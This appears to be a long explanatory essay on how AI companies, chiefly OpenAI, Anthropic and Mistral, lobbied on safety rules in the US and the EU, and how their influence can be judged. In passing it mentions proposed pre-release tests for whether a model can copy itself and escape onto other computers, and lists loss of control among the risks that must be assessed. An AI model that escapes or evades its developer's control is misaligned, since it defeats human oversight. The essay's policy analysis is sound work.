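# Lobbying by AI companies for industry-wide safety rules: what it has achieved

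## Why an AI company would ask to be regulated, and how its influence can be judged

Since 2023, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have asked governments to impose safety rules on their whole industry. These models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has made such requests part of its strategy. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google, Meta and the French company Mistral have taken part in many of the same policy fights, on one side or the other.

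The rules at issue deal with catastrophic risk, roughly the chance that an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a devastating cyberattack or escapes its developer's control. Companies more often lobby against regulation. There is a respectable economic explanation for why a company would ask to be regulated, and a less flattering one.

### The argument from competition

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, sets out the economic argument for industry-wide rules. To develop AI carefully, a company has to test its systems, study how people might misuse them, and sometimes delay or drop a product, all of which takes time and money. If being first to market is worth a lot, the delay may cost more than the testing. In most industries customers and courts punish unsafe products,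 but a buyer cannot inspect a neural network for safety, and much of the harm from an unsafe one falls on people who never bought it. A careful company therefore bears the full cost of its caution but gets only part of the benefit, while its rivals gain time to reach the market first. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. Microsoft made a similar argument in 2018, when it called for regulation of facial recognition, a technology it sold.

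Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's plan for testing its models for catastrophic risks and limiting those risks, applies the same reasoning. It warns that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the remedy has to be legislation, because the worst companies can endanger everyone however good the best ones are, and commercial competition will only intensify.

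There is little evidence on how much a company loses by adopting safeguards alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that firms investing heavily in risk mitigation "may" lose ground. In a February review of its framework, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had put its existing safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, and its policy concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". That September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of the company, described Anthropic as winning the AI race. The argument that companies need a common rule because acting alone puts them at a disadvantage is therefore a forecast about future, much more expensive safeguards. The same argument can also be used to excuse a company from acting alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic now only recommends for the whole industry some measures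 it had earlier presented as its own commitments.

### Two companies, two choices

Suppose companies A and B each choose between developing carefully and developing fast. The payoffs are invented, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose between being careful and going fast. If B is careful, A gets 3 points by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. A therefore gets one more point by going fast, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 1, when both could have had 3 by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the name when more than 1,200 employees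 of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development.

A law that fines a company 2 points for going fast changes the companies' choices. If its rival is careful, a company now gets 2 points for going fast and 3 for being careful. If its rival goes fast, it gets −1 for going fast and 0 for being careful. Both companies therefore choose to be careful, and both are better off than without the law. This is the whole case for asking to be regulated, and it holds only under three assumptions.

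Somebody has to enforce the rule. If the fine is 2 points and the chance of getting caught is 40 per cent, the expected fine is 0.8 points. That is less than the 1 point a company gains from speed, so companies start racing again.

The rule also has to cover every serious rival. If it binds A alone, B goes fast and gets 4 while A stays careful and gets 0, which is worse for A than no rule. China is the usual example of a rival that an American law cannot reach.

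Finally, the rule has to require something useful. The 3s in the table are based on the assumption that careful development lowers the risk. Amodei himself warns of "safety theater", meaning tests that waste time without protecting anyone.

An AI company may ask for regulation instead of making an agreement with its rivals because competition law generally forbids rivals to fix how much or how fast they produce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which it can do alone, but says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

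The table may also be too pessimistic. Askell and colleagues admit that coming second is often an advantage, since the latecomer can copy the leader's research, and that firms have much less reason to race if there is no prize for being first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any moment. Once the leader's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Racing is the only equilibrium when that risk is low. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm protects its own future, and no regulator is needed. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder if firms can hide what their internal models can do, so a disclosure rule could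 help even where a fine would be unnecessary. Restraint also requires firms to believe that the disaster could happen.

Competition does not always reduce spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which several firms build products on one provider's language model. Competition generally leads the product makers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider, which represents a frontier developer, may still spend too little because others receive part of the gain.

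### The claim to a hearing

Anthropic's strategy also rests on the claim that a company at the frontier sees what is coming before anyone else and that lawmakers will listen to it for that reason. On its policy page, Anthropic says it has a "front-row seat" but grants that only governments can make industry-wide rules with the force of law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and seek it from dominant technology companies with a stake in the answer. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, thinks lawmakers should consider Amodei's views but keep a "healthy skepticism", given how fast Anthropic's valuation was climbing.

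It is less clear how much influence a company gains from having a seat at the table. Anthropic had planned to use evidence that its models were crossing danger thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it said this had mostly failed. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Six weeks later, Claude Mythos, then unreleased, turned out to be able to find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. According to Axios, this jolted the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. This gave Anthropic a kind of influence, but through its product rather than its lobbying.

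The less flattering explanation is that companies ask for rules that suit them, because the rules require what they already do or burden smaller rivals more. Scholars call it regulatory capture when regulated firms shape regulation until it serves them instead of the public.

### What a company can ask for

"Regulation" covers anything from a promise to a ban, so it matters a good deal which rule a company has in mind.

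The weakest kind of safety commitment is a voluntary pledge. A company publishes a safety framework and promises to follow it, but nobody outside the company can enforce the promise or stop the company from rewriting the framework. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026. More than 16 frontier companies had made such pledges by the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when Anthropic argued that governments needed to enforce the transparency of these plans.

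A transparency law requires AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't prescribe what the frameworks must contain. A company with a weak plan can therefore comply by publishing it. Supporters hope that publicity will shame the company into improving the plan, and that legislators will learn from the reports what to require later.

In third-party evaluation, an outside body tests the models or audits the company's practices. How much this achieves depends almost entirely on who picks the evaluator, how much the evaluator may see, whether it can publish its findings, and what happens after a bad result.

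Liability makes a developer pay for the damage its models do. It doesn't deter a developer that could never pay, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little sign of that problem among the major AI companies. The larger weakness is that the developer pays only after the harm is done. Some bills therefore add pre-harm enforcement, which means penalties or court orders against a developer whose safety measures are inadequate, before anyone has been hurt.

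The strongest rules are licences, which a developer needs before it may act, and blocking power, a government's legal power to stop a model's release or use. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asked for blocking power over models that outside testing shows to be unacceptably dangerous, and compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. By then the US government was improvising something similar. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another, all "with few rules or transparency". A company facing such blocks may well prefer a statute that defines when the government can impose them.

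The order is only rough, because heavy liability can worry a company more than a lenient audit, and a licensing requirement restricts companies very little if the government never refuses a licence.

A law's threshold can matter as much as the kind of rule it sets. The threshold is the amount of compute (the number of calculations used in training), training cost or revenue above which the law applies to a developer. Frazier says that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set it at $500 million in annual revenue, and that startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the costs. A low threshold burdens small firms, but a high one may exempt a serious rival, which would break the second assumption behind the payoff table.

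The other is preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, while a federal ceiling prevents them from doing so. The same national safety standard can therefore raise or lower protection, depending on what it does to existing state laws.

### How a bill becomes law

In Congress and in nearly every state, a bill has to pass two chambers. A member introduces it and the leadership sends it to one or more committees, which hold hearings, take letters from supporters and opponents, and then amend the bill, approve it or let it die. If it gets through committee, the full chamber votes, and the other chamber repeats the process. Both must pass the same text. The governor or the president then signs the bill or vetoes it, and overriding a veto usually takes two-thirds of each chamber. In the US Senate, most bills also need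 60 of the 100 votes to end debate.

Companies have most to gain at the amendment stage, where opponents can narrow a bill they cannot defeat. In California, an organisation can formally take a "support if amended" position, which means it will back a bill only if the author makes stated changes. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces the amendments to one California bill on disclosing the data used to train AI. Critics complained that its terms were vague and that it would expose trade secrets, and committee amendments reduced the required disclosure from "a description" to "a high-level summary". After further complaints, Senate amendments limited the bill to generative AI and to a system's original developer.

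### Four tests of influence

The most obvious measure of a company's influence, the number of its requests that appear in the final text, is also the easiest to distort, because a company may ask only for what it expects to get. Amodei came close to saying that Anthropic did this when he wrote in June 2026 that measures such as transparency laws were "not enough" but "felt like all that was possible". A company may also ask for what it already does. When a working group set up by California's governor drafted recommendations on frontier AI in 2025, Anthropic welcomed the draft and noted that many of the recommendations matched its existing practices. A law based on them would count as a success for Anthropic but change little about how it operates, though the match might still reflect real influence if the drafters used the company's practices as their model. Counting matches can also understate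 the influence of a company that asks for more than it wants, because it will appear to have lost even if it got what it wanted.

Tracing who persuaded whom, and when, comes closer to showing what caused a change. If a legislator rewrites a clause soon after a company's letter, and a committee report cites the letter, that is fairly good evidence that the company influenced the change. But universities, startups and rival companies may have asked for the same thing that week, and legislators have their own reasons to credit one source and not another. Much of the contact also leaves no public record. For example, the public knows that OpenAI helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", a petition by employees, because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters.

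Judging a company's influence also means estimating what would have happened without it. Base rates help a little. *AI Watermarking* (2026) examines 43 legislative documents from the United States and the European Union on labelling AI-generated content. Seven became law, and none of the ten federal bills was among them. Because bills usually fail, a bill's defeat is weak evidence that a company's opposition mattered. A bill that passes with a company's support is better evidence of influence, but it also had an author, other backers and a governor willing to sign. Amodei credits Anthropic with "helping to pass" laws in California, New York and Illinois, which could mean anything from decisive lobbying to a letter of support. Nobody can rerun the session without the company to check an estimate of its influence, and people tend to favour estimates that fit what they already believe.

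The last test is to compare what a company says in public with what it says in private, through its lobbyists, its trade associations or draft texts that it circulates to legislators. A company that praises regulation publicly while working to weaken it privately may have plenty of influence, but not the kind it claims. Private positions mostly come to light through leaks, and the person leaking chooses what to leak. They can also be misread, since a draft may be an opening position in a negotiation, and a trade association may fight a bill that one of its members supports. Companies also change their minds. Anthropic argued for transparency laws in 2025 and for mandatory testing in 2026, saying that the risks had become plain. Comparing a private letter from 2025 with a public essay from 2026 would therefore seem to show a contradiction where there may have been none.

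## OpenAI's call for licences and the voluntary commitments of 2023

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He wanted the government to require licences for developers of the most capable models. According to The Decoder, Senator Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not remember the last time companies had come to plead for regulation.

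### What Altman asked for

Altman first said that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above some level of capability. He was more definite when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman asked for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He wanted the agency to be able to take licences away and to enforce safety standards, with specific tests that a model has to pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He also wanted independent audits by experts who worked for neither the company nor the agency. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that losing a licence could put a company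 out of business, Altman replied, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law should cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though the number would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, for example whether it can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Startups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would not need a licence. OpenAI would not need one for the time being either. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today".

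Six days later OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than human experts in most fields. They proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how developers deployed their models. The leading developers might also agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year. As a first step, companies could voluntarily adopt some of the measures such an agency might one day require, and individual countries could then make them law. For less capable models, they opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

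OpenAI was therefore asking for strict rules on products it did not yet sell. The request could still have been sincere, since a licensing agency takes years to set up and a government that waits for a dangerous model to appear will act too late. But asking in 2023 required very little of OpenAI, and a better test of its position would come once its models were closer to falling under those rules.

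The other witnesses disagreed about the agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and leave enforcement to existing regulators. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs.

### Pledges in place of a law

The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. In September 2023 the subcommittee's two leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a legislative framework that included licences for advanced general-purpose models. Congress has not passed a licensing law.

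Instead of licensing, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Other commitments dealt with rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated sound and images, and public reports on what models can do. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so it too applied to future products.

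The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. In the fact sheet announcing the deal, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House promised an executive order and an effort to pass bipartisan legislation.

In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum has no legal power over its members, but it gives them a place to share information about risks and publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice.

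President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It legally required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and how the model did in safety tests. This requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order set no minimum score for the tests, so a company could report very poor results and still release the model.

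President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. He could do this without Congress, which would have had to act to repeal a statute. The revocation ended the legal duty but left the voluntary commitments in place.

| What Altman asked for in May 2023 | What existed by the end of January 2025 |
|---|---|
| An agency that grants and revokes licences | Nothing |
| Tests that a model must pass before release | A promise to test; the duty to report results had lapsed |
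| Independent audits | A promise of outside red-teaming; voluntary government access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |

### How far the companies kept their promises

The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the wording of the eight commitments to draw up 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

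On average, the companies met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but that is impossible if, as it reports, eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which companies also do to market them.

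A low score may mean only that a company did not publish what it had done. The signers had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. Some high scores are also hard to interpret. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. The researchers also had to decide for themselves what vague promises such as "advancing privacy" required.

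The scores do not show whether the commitments changed anything, which is a bigger problem for judging influence. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies 41 per cent. The Forum may have helped its members comply, but companies that already did this work were more likely to found or join it. The July 2023 signers also did much better than the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues think the commitments were closer to what the July signers already did. Two months before OpenAI signed, Altman had told the Senate that the company already used outside red-teamers.

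### From licences to "disastrous"

OpenAI's position had changed considerably by March 2025, when it answered the Trump administration's request for ideas for a national AI plan. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which developers would give the federal government access to their models and knowledge in return for relief from state regulation. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year and argued that such a patchwork would slow American companies in their competition with China. Because the partnership would be voluntary, the proposal would have limited state regulation while putting few federal requirements in its place.

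On 8 May 2025 Altman testified in the Senate again. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the commerce committee, asked how harmful it would be if America created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, needed to set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses, from Microsoft, the chip company AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave, all said yes.

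Altman was worried about competition. He said a leading model needs computing power, algorithms and data, and a country that restricts any of them will fall behind. If rules stop American companies from building the best products, he argued, people will use somebody else's. He also worried that governments would set standards too early, and preferred that the industry work them out first and a government body adopt them afterwards. Much of this is an argument against limits on training data and construction. It is less relevant to whether somebody should test a finished model before its release, as he had recommended two years earlier.

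When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said it was not and that "some policy is good". But he said he had become more afraid of rules going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works".

The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, described a "pivot to jingoism and opposing all meaningful regulation". Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023, and Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that another party now held power. "All meaningful regulation" is too strong, given Altman's answer to Schatz. But Cruz gave Altman an obvious opening to say that much more powerful models were an exception, and he did not take it. This weakens the defence that Cruz's question was loaded and that Altman had only ever wanted licences for such models.

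Altman's motives are harder to establish. He may have changed his mind about the costs of regulation, or adapted to an administration that disliked it. OpenAI also had more to lose, with over 500 million people using ChatGPT every week. These explanations are compatible, and his testimony doesn't show which are true, because any of them could have led him to say the same things.

### The pledges of Seoul and Paris

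Governments meanwhile continued to obtain voluntary commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

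This pledge goes further on paper than the White House commitments, which contain no promise to stop, but each company chooses its own limit and decides whether a model has crossed it. As with other voluntary pledges, companies face no penalties for breaking it.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Its text, as given in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. They also promise ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The wording on independent evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could probably comply without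 changing what it already does.

Another passage promises strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The promise could matter a lot in a country that has such standards, though a company there would normally have to obey them anyway. Where no authority has set any, the promise requires nothing. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the signers agreed on no common risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

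Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, so even strict enforcement would not have bound some of the signers' most serious rivals. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies.

### What the advocacy changed

Altman did not get any of the three things he requested in 2023. OpenAI did get the voluntary first step it had suggested in *Governance of superintelligence*, but that step was also the least demanding for the companies.

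The best evidence that Altman persuaded anyone is the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published four months after hearing him. But at the same hearing Marcus had also asked for an agency, and Booker had mentioned that Welch and Senator Michael Bennet already had a bill to regulate this area. Altman probably made the idea more respectable, since it is harder to call licensing hostile to the industry when the head of its best-known company wants it. The compute threshold in Biden's order is weaker evidence of his influence, because many researchers, as well as Altman, had called compute the easiest measure.

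Congress probably would not have passed a licensing law even if OpenAI had kept asking for one. By May 2025, when Altman was opposing the idea, it had so little support that Schatz, a Democrat, told the hearing that nobody even on his side was proposing European-style approval before release.

The promises of 2023 may also have delayed binding rules by making them look less urgent, but the timing gives this only modest support. The White House announced its plan for an executive order together with the commitments and issued the order about three months later, so the promises did not replace the one binding measure within its power. They may have taken some pressure off Congress, but Congress had passed no comparable law for social media either, as several senators complained at the 2023 hearing. There is a stronger case that OpenAI's proposal of March 2025 contributed to delay, because it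 aimed to remove state rules without replacing them with binding federal ones.

OpenAI had privately lobbied in Brussels to keep general-purpose models like its own out of the strictest rules of the EU's AI Act. This fits what Altman told Hirono about the models of the day, though it looks bad beside the company's call for licences. The real reversal came publicly, at a Senate hearing. In 2026, OpenAI returned to Congress with its own federal proposal.

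## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

European lawmakers were working on binding rules for AI well before Altman asked the US Senate to require licences. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, each amended the proposal before reaching a deal on a common text in December 2023. The Act became law in 2024. AI companies had little say in whether Europe would regulate them, so they lobbied over how strict the rules would be.

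### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

The Commission's first proposal regulated AI systems according to their use. A system for screening job applicants or marking exams counted as "high-risk", and its provider had to meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. This scheme doesn't suit a model like GPT-3 well, because the same model can both rank job applicants and write poems. The final Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models.

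The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model: writing technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

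The threshold for these extra duties is 10²⁵ operations of training compute, a tenth of the figure in Biden's executive order. The official text of the provision, the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model above the threshold has the "high impact capabilities" that create systemic risk. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. The Commission said that such a training run cost tens of millions and that only a handful of companies made models this large. A fixed threshold covers more companies as training runs grow. The Commission can change it, but it is still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026, as given in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

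Developers who release their models under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from some of the basic duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. This matters to Meta and Mistral, which have both released the weights of many models.

The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It therefore comes closer to covering every serious rival than an American state law does, although a developer can still avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe.

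### OpenAI's requests of 2022

OpenAI started lobbying on the Act before it released ChatGPT. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, the employees worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. An official who knew about the talks told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

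In a seven-page paper for Commission and Council officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though customers could use it for high-risk purposes. Microsoft and Google held much the same view. They wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply a model to a risky use, not on the company that built it.

| What OpenAI asked for in September 2022 | What happened |
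|---|---|
| Do not class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Parliament's text of June 2023 put them in a separate category with fewer duties; the final Act also has a separate category |
| Drop an amendment making a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work | Parliament left the amendment out, and it is not in the final Act |
| Exempt minor help in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Lawmakers added an exemption for systems that do not materially affect decisions |
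| Let providers update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first | Perrigo reports no matching change |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said of the second request, "They got what they asked for." The matches are good evidence that OpenAI's interests prevailed, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI caused the changes. Two far larger companies were also lobbying for the first request, and lawmakers had their own reason to grant it, because rules written for recruitment software make little sense for every product built on a language model.

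OpenAI ended up with more regulation than the Commission proposed in 2021, since that draft contained no special duties for general-purpose models, but with less than some of the 2022 amendments would have imposed. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had supported the new category for "foundation models", as lawmakers then called the most powerful general-purpose models.

TIME contrasted these documents with Altman's public calls for regulation. The contrast is less damning because OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's Senate testimony and about a much weaker model. But in May 2023, the same month he testified, Altman himself told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning.

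A better objection came from Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who said OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but refused when they offered to make those measures a legal minimum. OpenAI did describe its measures at length in the paper and suggested they were a reason not to class its systems as high-risk. In its defence, the high-risk rules would have required much more than OpenAI was already doing. But it could have proposed a narrower binding rule based on its own practice, and none of the requests Perrigo describes did that.

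### Mistral and the fight of autumn 2023

By autumn 2023, Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, favoured a tiered system. Developers of the most capable foundation models would have to red-team them before release and submit to outside audits afterwards.

Mistral, founded that April, and the German startup Aleph Alpha opposed the plan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should regulate products, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised Mistral, and the company opened a lobbying office over the summer, according to *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), a statement by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence.

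In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that rejected binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish basic information about each model's capabilities and limits, but would at first face no penalties for breaking the code. The paper put the whole Act at risk because the other negotiators needed the support of large member states.

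The negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. The three governments lost on the main point, because the Act imposes legal duties on general-purpose models and enforces those duties with fines. But they won some concessions. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, open-source models got exemptions, and the strictest duties start at a threshold far above any model that Mistral had released by then.

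Observers disagreed about who had won. Corporate Europe Observatory and two partner groups complained that lawmakers had "largely exempted" general-purpose AI (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). This is fair for models below the threshold but overstated for those above it, whose developers must test them and reduce their risks. Huang, reporting for The Information when Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, also wrote that lawmakers gave in to France, Germany and Italy. She reported that the three governments had argued that strict rules would slow down companies like Mistral and Aleph Alpha without making AI safer.

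Corporate Europe Observatory blamed American companies at least as much as European ones. It calculated that 86 per cent of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. The figure does not show that industry persuaded the officials, and the Commission was not the institution that blocked the talks. Google and Microsoft had been asking for lighter rules for some time, but a French minister can defend a French startup much more easily than a large American company. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a small investment in Mistral, and some members of Parliament wondered whether Mistral had been representing other companies' interests as well as its own, though the investment does not prove that it had.

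### Writing the code of practice

The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but says little about how. The code of practice fills in the details, so the lobbying moved there. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

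Developers had separate workshops with the experts, which campaigners considered an unfair advantage. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues this at length. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported the group's conclusion that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code. It added that the US government's mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the code. Google objected to the drafts' requirements on outside testing and copyright. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said early in 2025 that the company would not sign the code as it then stood.

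The final code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each such model before releasing it. They must assess four risks in particular: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Unlike a transparency law, the code prescribes much of what a safety framework must contain. However, companies send most of the material to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

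Industry won only part of what it wanted. Google had objected to outside testing, but the code still requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The experts also moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider. Campaigners attributed this change to industry influence. But the experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about catastrophic risks, and they may simply have had different priorities from the campaigners.

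### Who signed, and what signing changes

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. Anthropic was among the warmest supporters and said the code reflected principles it had long defended. Google signed despite warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security and called the copyright rules an overreach, which suggests that it objected more to other parts of the code than to the safety rules. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Meta's Joel Kaplan argued that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

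Signing the code changes less than the publicity implied, because Meta, which refused, has the same duties under the Act as Anthropic, which signed. The European Commission says a company can show that it complies either by following the code or by "alternative adequate means". Signatories know in advance what the AI Office will check, while a company that refuses has to work out its own method and persuade the AI Office that it is good enough, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. Signing does not protect a company from investigation, but it may lower a fine, because the Commission has to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets one.

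The code is more detailed than the White House commitments of 2023, but the larger difference is that a company that ignores the code must still comply with the Act.

### The delay of 2026

On 3 July 2025, a week before the final code came out, nearly 50 chief executives of European companies wrote a letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on parts of the Act for two years. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* notes that they wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. According to BeBeez, Mistral's founders signed the letter, alongside large companies such as Mercedes-Benz. The same month, Mistral agreed to sign the code for complying with the general-purpose model rules it had asked to delay.

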